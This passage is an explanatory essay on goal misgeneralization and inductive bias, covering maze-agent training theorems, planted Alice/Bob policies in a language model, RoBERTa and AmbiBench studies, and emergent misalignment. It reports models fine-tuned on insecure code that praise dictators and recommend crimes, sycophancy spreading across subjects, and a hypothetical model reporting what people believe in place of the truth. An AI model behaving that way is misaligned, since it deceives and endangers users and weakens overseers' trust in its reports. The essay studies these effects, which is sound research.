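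Standard training aims for the highest average reward over a fixed mix of levels, but in practice it only gets within some margin of it. The first theorem shows that if the share of distinguishing levels in the mix is no larger than this margin, training may produce an agent that pursues the rival goal everywhere. Suppose distinguishing levels make up 1% of the mix, and training gets within 0.01 of the best average. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so it counts as well trained. If every level in use is distinguishing and the mouse loses more than 0.8 on each, its average loss rises above 0.8.

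The second theorem concerns training that minimizes the agent's worst regret. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward in a level and the best possible reward there. During training, an adversary chooses the levels with the most regret. Perfect play in every level gives zero regret, so an agent whose worst regret is within 0.01 of that ideal loses at most 0.01 in any level, and therefore at most 0.01 on average over any mix of levels. The corner-seeking mouse can't meet this bound, because the adversary would choose levels where the cheese isn't in the corner.

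The first theorem shows only that failure is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of their analysis, so they can't say how often failure would happen. An agent biased toward cheese could learn the right goal without any distinguishing levels. Inductive bias hardly matters in the second theorem, because the adversary's levels rule out any rival goal that would lose much reward.

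The researchers tested both kinds of training on three maze tasks. The table shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be for standard training to produce the intended goal.

| Task | Rival goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | reach the dish | 1% |
| Chests that need keys to open | collect as many keys as possible | 10% |

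Methods based on regret usually needed fewer distinguishing levels. They store levels where the agent seems to do badly and return to them often. In the corner task, all of these methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The best one also made small edits to the stored levels and used a separate program to calculate the highest possible reward in each. It still worked well in all three tasks when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

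For most real tasks, no program can calculate the highest possible reward. When the method had to estimate it from the agent's best score so far, it did worse than standard training on the chest task. Distinguishing levels had few chests, so the agent rarely got a high score on them by chance. The method therefore underestimated how much the agent could improve on these levels and used them too little in training, although they would have corrected the agent.

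The method also needs distinguishing levels. If the original mix contained none, it could work only if its edits could create some. The reward in those levels has to be correct too. That is easy with cheese, since a program can check whether the mouse has reached it. If the goal is to do what a person meant, someone has to judge each strange situation the search finds, and people may misjudge some of them, as with the diamond and the faked camera picture.

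### The same questions with a different prefix

In the experiments so far, researchers had to infer the learner's bias from its behaviour. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) put a known bias into a language model, then trained the model with reinforcement learning and observed the result.

Researchers fine-tuned a small pretrained model, Gemma 3 1B, on answers to 375 multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared with each of two prefixes, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". Half the answers began with "I am Alice" and were correct after prefix A but refusals after prefix B. The other half began with "I am Bob" and were refusals after prefix A but correct after prefix B. After fine-tuning, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

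The researchers then used reinforcement learning on 480 questions with prefix A, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy after prefix A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65.1%. After prefix B, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero on the same kind of questions. The model could still answer them, since it did so after prefix A. When the researchers trained on prefix B instead, the results were reversed, and the model came to answer as Bob.

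The drop to zero also occurred in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the prefixes. In another version, where the two policies reasoned in English and Chinese instead of using names, the model still answered a few questions correctly after the prefix it hadn't trained on.

A simple model explains what happened. Suppose the language model follows policy i with probability wᵢ, and that policy earns an average reward of rᵢ in training. Let r̄ be the average reward over all the policies. Each probability depends on an adjustable score, and training changes the score at the rate

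wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

If a policy earns less than the average reward, its wᵢ falls, as Bob's did. If two policies tie for the highest reward, rᵢ − r̄ is the same for both, so the one with the larger wᵢ gains faster and training widens its initial lead.

Another of their experiments includes such a tie. The prefixes were years, and the model learned three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The policies supplied 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning answers, respectively. The researchers then trained the model on questions marked 2025. The policies with the 2025 and 2026 cutoffs both answer these, so they earn the same reward if they answer equally well. After training, the model followed the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time. That policy had started with more weight than the 2026 one, and it fit the new examples.

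The researchers next trained the model on questions marked 2026, and it followed the 2026 cutoff 96% of the time. Its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because it would not answer them under any of the three policies.

Training mostly selected among policies that the model already had. "Answer every question" is shorter than any of those policies and would have earned just as much reward, but the fine-tuned model almost never followed it, so simplicity doesn't explain these results. The researchers deliberately gave the model those policies and marked them with obvious prefixes, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training leaves a model with a similar mixture.

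## Whether pretraining on human text makes the bias more human

Most of the networks in the last section started from random weights. Today's language models are fine-tuned after training on an enormous amount of human writing, which should give them many of the concepts teachers have in mind. But a model can have a concept and still not use it when it learns a new rule. Researchers can check whether it does with the same kind of test, in which the examples fit two rules.

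### Grammatical rules and surface rules

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran this test on RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained twelve versions, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the published version, which they estimated was trained on about 30 billion words.

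They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" somewhere before "a". A model could use either the grammatical rule or the surface rule. The grammatical rule requires some knowledge of sentence structure, since "Cats who eat mice are purring" fits it and "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not. Pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, such as sentence length and capital letters, gave 20 tasks. In the test sentences, the two rules gave opposite answers.

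Nearly all the models could learn nearly all the features when the examples fit only one rule. When the examples fit both a surface rule and a grammatical one, the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words regularly favored the grammatical rule, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time.

The researchers measured the strength of these preferences by replacing a few training sentences with distinguishing examples that supported the grammatical rule.

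| Words of pretraining | Distinguishing examples needed for grammar to overtake the surface rule |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | 0.1% or fewer |

In a training set of 10,000 sentences, 0.1% is ten examples. Pretraining therefore made the grammatical rule much easier to teach, but the models needed far more text to prefer the rule than to represent it. This complicates the hope that a model will find the intended rule once it has the right concepts.

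The preference also varied with the rival feature. Models rarely relied on sentence length, for instance, but they relied heavily on capital letters. People might do the same, since if every word were capitalized in one class of sentences but not in the other, most people would probably notice that before anything about the verbs. The study is good evidence that pretraining can change a model's bias a great deal, but a bias toward grammatical features isn't necessarily a human one.

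### Finding the feature a teacher has in mind

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) compared models with people. Its test, AmbiBench, uses sentences such as "The researcher is in the museum", each labelled X or Y. The label might depend on whether the subject is human or whether the place is indoors. The test has three such pairs of features. The models learned from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. People and models saw 20 sentences one at a time and guessed each label before seeing the right answer.

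The best model, a large one from OpenAI with extra training on human feedback, did significantly better than the participants. A large OpenAI model without that training did worse than the participants. But training on human feedback made a smaller model worse. All the models fell well short of an ideal learner, which would make no mistakes once the examples had identified the feature.

Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the feedback data had included ambiguous lessons. They took the large model that had not had feedback training, fine-tuned it on 272 short lessons from four of the tasks, in which both features varied, and tested it on the other two tasks. It caught up with the feedback-trained model. Fine-tuning on similar lessons in which only one feature varied gave no improvement. This is encouraging for the idea of teaching a learner how to interpret examples, because what the model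 learned from so few lessons carried over to features that weren't in them.

AmbiBench mostly measures how well a learner uses distinguishing examples. If the two features vary independently and evenly, the chance that the wrong one still fits after n sentences is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 1 in 512 after ten sentences. A learner with an odd bias could do well, as long as it considered the right feature and quickly dropped the wrong one.

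One part of the study did use examples that fit either feature. Participants and models saw one example of each class, with an instruction that withheld the name of the category. People and many of the models scored about 50%, as if guessing, except that people scored 100% when the feature was negation, as in "may not be in the film studio". Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negation stands out to people but not to models. This difference in bias is small, but it appeared when the examples didn't settle the answer, which is the situation that matters most here.

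### Numbers and a made-up verb

The AmbiBench models date from 2022, and more recent comparisons are less favourable to language models. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people and models on Tenenbaum's number game. People switched flexibly between mathematical rules and similarity to the numbers shown, while the models relied more on rules. People also generalized from a single example, but the models needed more.

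Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and models an invented verb, "blorked". The learners saw only active sentences, such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___", and learned which nouns went in which blank. In the first experiment, white things blorked red things, a pattern that no English verb follows. The test included passive sentences, such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___".

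People placed the nouns as accurately in passive sentences as in active ones, but every model did worse on the passives. The results were similar when buildings blorked vehicles, a pattern resembling that of a few uncommon verbs such as "shelter". In a third experiment, run only on the models, humans blorked drinks. Several models now handled the passive well, including BERT, which had failed in both earlier experiments. Wilson and Frank conclude that these models treated "blorked" like "drink" or "sip" and reused what they knew about those verbs. People could use the general relation between active and passive sentences even when the verb had no plausible meaning.

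The largest of these models had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the result may not hold for the best models. The researchers excluded 16 of the 56 people in the first experiment, mostly because they hadn't learned the active sentences well enough. That seems fair, since the question was how people extend a lesson they have learned. At least in these models, pretraining helped most when the new lesson resembled something common in the text.

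### When a lesson about code changes other answers

The best-known case of surprising generalization in pretrained models comes from Jan Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned language models in 2025 on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a model trained this way began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, and it largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

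The training examples fit both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broad rule "be harmful". The training data contained no questions about topics like history or cooking, which would distinguish the two. The broad rule may also be easier to learn. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites Soligo and colleagues, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on a single task.

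The broad rule could be the more human interpretation. Someone who caught a programmer slipping security flaws into a customer's code would distrust that programmer's advice on other subjects, but wouldn't distrust a teacher who wrote the same code for a class. If models learn about character this way, their bias resembles ours, but a developer who wanted only the narrow behaviour still gets the wrong rule.

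Nadaf's experiments give this explanation some support. Nadaf gave a 14-billion-parameter model the same text after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects and existed before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern of activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern had no effect. Adding the reckless-versus-careful pattern to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

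But blocking the pattern also removed the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it didn't separate the two rules. Nadaf also repeated the comparison between insecure code and the same code presented as teaching material. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the teaching version. The contrast that best supports the explanation from character was missing, or even reversed.

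Other results are also hard to explain by character alone, because people's opinion of an adviser would hardly depend on whether the advice arrived as code or how long the answers were. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code that returned the same advice, and rewrote the insecure code as answers to people asking for advice. In both directions, models trained on the rewritten data became less misaligned than models trained on the originals, by an average of 52.5% across the datasets. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but that this was largely due to a difference in response length. When the lengths were evened out, researchers could make the models misaligned repeatedly.

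*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of this broad generalization as still contested. Both sides may be partly right, since a model could have something like a concept of character and still apply it based on superficial features of the data.

### How far a lesson spreads

Researchers can partly predict the spread without agreeing on its cause. Li, Dai and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on 822 test prompts before the harmful fine-tuning, and measured how far each prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the prompts that had been closer. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best prediction, so forecasts for single prompts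 are probably less accurate.

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a relation between how often models behave badly in one subject area and how often they do in others. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on unsafe advice about either medicine or extreme sports. They then measured how often each model gave unsafe advice on that subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. They ran similar experiments with sycophantic answers.

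They converted each rate to the probit scale, which gives the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. On this scale 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If z stands for a converted rate, the results lay close to a straight line:

z in the new subject = α + β × (z in the trained subject).

α and β depend on the two subjects, but roughly the same line fitted all five models. The fit was close (R² of at least 0.9) for all 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison. When the researchers predicted the results of a model they had left out of the fit, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, so the other models' results predicted a model's sycophancy better than its unsafe advice.

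Training for longer or at a different learning rate mostly moved a model along its line. Two standard ways of restraining fine-tuning, weight decay and low-rank updates, hardly changed the slope β. A developer who used them to reduce the spread would mainly teach the lesson less well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They tried several learning schedules and found no strong case of a model that stayed better aligned while fitting the training data equally well.

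The slope did change when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three neighbouring layers of the network. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. From medicine to home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three.

Suppose that α is −1 in both cases (an invented value). When half of a model's medical answers are unsafe, both lines predict that 16% of its answers about home repairs will be unsafe. When 98% of the medical answers are unsafe, the prediction is about 60% for the model trained in its first layers and 40% for the one trained in its last layers. The benefit of training the last layers appears once the model has learned to give unsafe medical answers consistently, as the researchers also observed.

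Both models start from the same pretraining and see the same examples, so the difference in spread comes from which layers are trained. This is strong evidence that pretraining on human text doesn't determine what a set of examples will teach, but weaker evidence that developers can control the result. Training the last layers reduced the unsafe spread without ending it, and made no difference to the spread of sycophancy, which appeared about as often in new subjects as in the trained one. Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why the choice of layers matters, so nobody can predict whether it will work for another behaviour.

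### Examples in a prompt and examples in training

Putting examples in a prompt takes much less compute than fine-tuning on them. If a model learned the same rule from them either way, a developer could use prompts to preview the effect of a training set. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in 18 pretrained models with up to 13 billion parameters.

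They used artificial languages, in which a grammar generates strings of symbols, so that the material could not have been in any model's pretraining data. After giving a model some example strings, they checked whether it assigned new correct strings a higher probability than strings with one mistake. On their scale, 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With enough examples, such as 512, fine-tuning brought every model above 0.99. Learning from up to 32 examples in the prompt gave far less even results, with averages for model families ranging from 0.59 to 0.78.

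The researchers then tested whether the same strings were easy or difficult for both methods. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples grew. The model's existing preferences probably dominate in both cases when there are few examples, but each method learns the language in its own way as more are added. Trying the examples in a prompt would therefore become a less reliable preview of the other method as their number grew.

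The choice of symbols also affected learning from prompts more than it affected fine-tuning. Learning from the prompt gave its worst results when the same grammar used symbols that were rare in pretraining. A person might also struggle with an unfamiliar alphabet, but the change of symbols did not make the rule itself harder.

This comparison is a limited test of bias, because two learners can find the same strings difficult and still choose different rules when given examples that fit both rules. The models tested were also base models, without the further training that makes an assistant. A more direct test would give both methods the same ambiguous examples, as in the RoBERTa study, and compare the rules learned.

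### How varied data can favour a rule

The variety of pretraining data, as well as the concepts in it, may shape a model's bias. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on patterns like the "ledidi" that babies recognize. Each problem showed three symbols in the pattern ABA or ABB, then two new symbols, and the network had to add a third to complete the same pattern. After "dog cup cup", for example, "pen hat" should continue with "hat".

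The researchers also built a shortcut into some training sets, in which half the symbols appeared only in position A and the other half only in position B. A network could then identify the pattern by remembering the usual role of the third symbol, without comparing it with the first two. Both rules fit all the training problems. To distinguish them, the researchers swapped the symbols' roles at test time.

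With 100 symbols, the networks learned the shortcut and failed the swapped test. With much larger vocabularies, they passed it, even though the training problems still fit both rules. A natural explanation is that the shortcut's description length grows with the vocabulary, while the rule that compares symbols stays the same length. The shortcut has to record each symbol's role, which takes one bit per symbol, so it needs 100 bits for 100 symbols and 10,000 bits for 10,000.

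The network's design mattered much less. Even a plain network without attention, the mechanism that lets transformers relate one position to another, succeeded and failed in the same pattern. In the parenthesis experiments, by contrast, adding a layer could change which rule a network learned. Both rules there were short, and more varied strings of parentheses wouldn't have made either one longer.

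Li and Webb's networks never saw human text, but their result suggests one way pretraining could help. Human writing covers so many subjects that memorizing a separate answer for each would take far more space than learning what they have in common. However, variety makes a learner less likely to adopt an unintended interpretation only if that interpretation gets longer as the data grows. "Say what the raters will approve of" is just as short for a thousand subjects as for one, so a wider range of subjects wouldn't discourage it.

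### A test based on how children learn words

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether ordinary next-word training gives a model the overhypothesis that toddlers seem to form, that things with the same name share a shape. Cacioli trained small transformers, with 3.4 to 25.6 million parameters, on artificial sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", in which the three invented adjectives gave a shape, a colour and a texture. Blickets were one of 32 kinds of object, and all objects of the same kind had the same shape but varied in colour and texture.

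The models always gave the right shape a higher probability than a wrong one for the nouns in their training data. For new nouns they scored between 51% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Cacioli takes this as evidence that they hadn't learned the general pattern. But the models had to identify the shape of a new kind of object without seeing any example of it. Even a child who knew that names go with shapes couldn't do that, so the score doesn't show whether the models had the overhypothesis.

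In a smaller but better-designed follow-up, Cacioli first gave the model one sentence about a new noun, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and then asked about the shape of a zull. The right answer moved up from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28, but it moved up almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The model had become more likely to repeat a shape it had just seen, whatever the noun.

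Even this result has a simpler explanation than a missing overhypothesis. The model had never adjusted its internal codes for the new nouns, and it represented them almost identically. A child can hear the difference between "zull" and another new word, but a learner that can't tell them apart can't attach a shape to just one of them. Cacioli also notes that the repetitive sentences may have encouraged shortcuts. The experiment shows that a small model can memorize all its lessons without using the pattern they share, but it is poor evidence about large models trained on varied human text.

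### Cases that no person has judged

Both ways of predicting how far a lesson spreads depend on judgements of the answers. To fit a line between medicine and home repairs, Mukherjee and colleagues needed to know how many answers in each subject were unsafe. They had another language model judge the answers, using written descriptions of unsafe advice. If nobody could write such a description for a subject, they would have no rates to plot. They also couldn't rely much on a line fitted to other subjects, because the slope and intercept vary between pairs of subjects.

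The distance that Li, Dai and colleagues measured doesn't have this problem, since it needs only the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. A developer could calculate it for a question that no person can answer. But the researchers established the link between distance and behaviour on questions whose answers a judging model could score, and even those scores correlated with human ones at only about 0.6. The link might not hold for very unfamiliar questions.

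If the effects of fine-tuning did fade on questions far from the training examples, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice would behave almost normally on questions far from medicine, which would be reassuring. However, a model fine-tuned to be honest about ordinary matters might also show little effect of that training on questions far from any in the lesson, which would be worrying. Nobody has shown that honesty fades in this way, but developers would have good reason to check before relying on honesty training for such questions.

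The difficulty would remain even if a model generalized exactly as people do. In the example of the diamond in the vault, the model could still learn to report either what is true or what people would believe, since human text contains plenty of examples of both.
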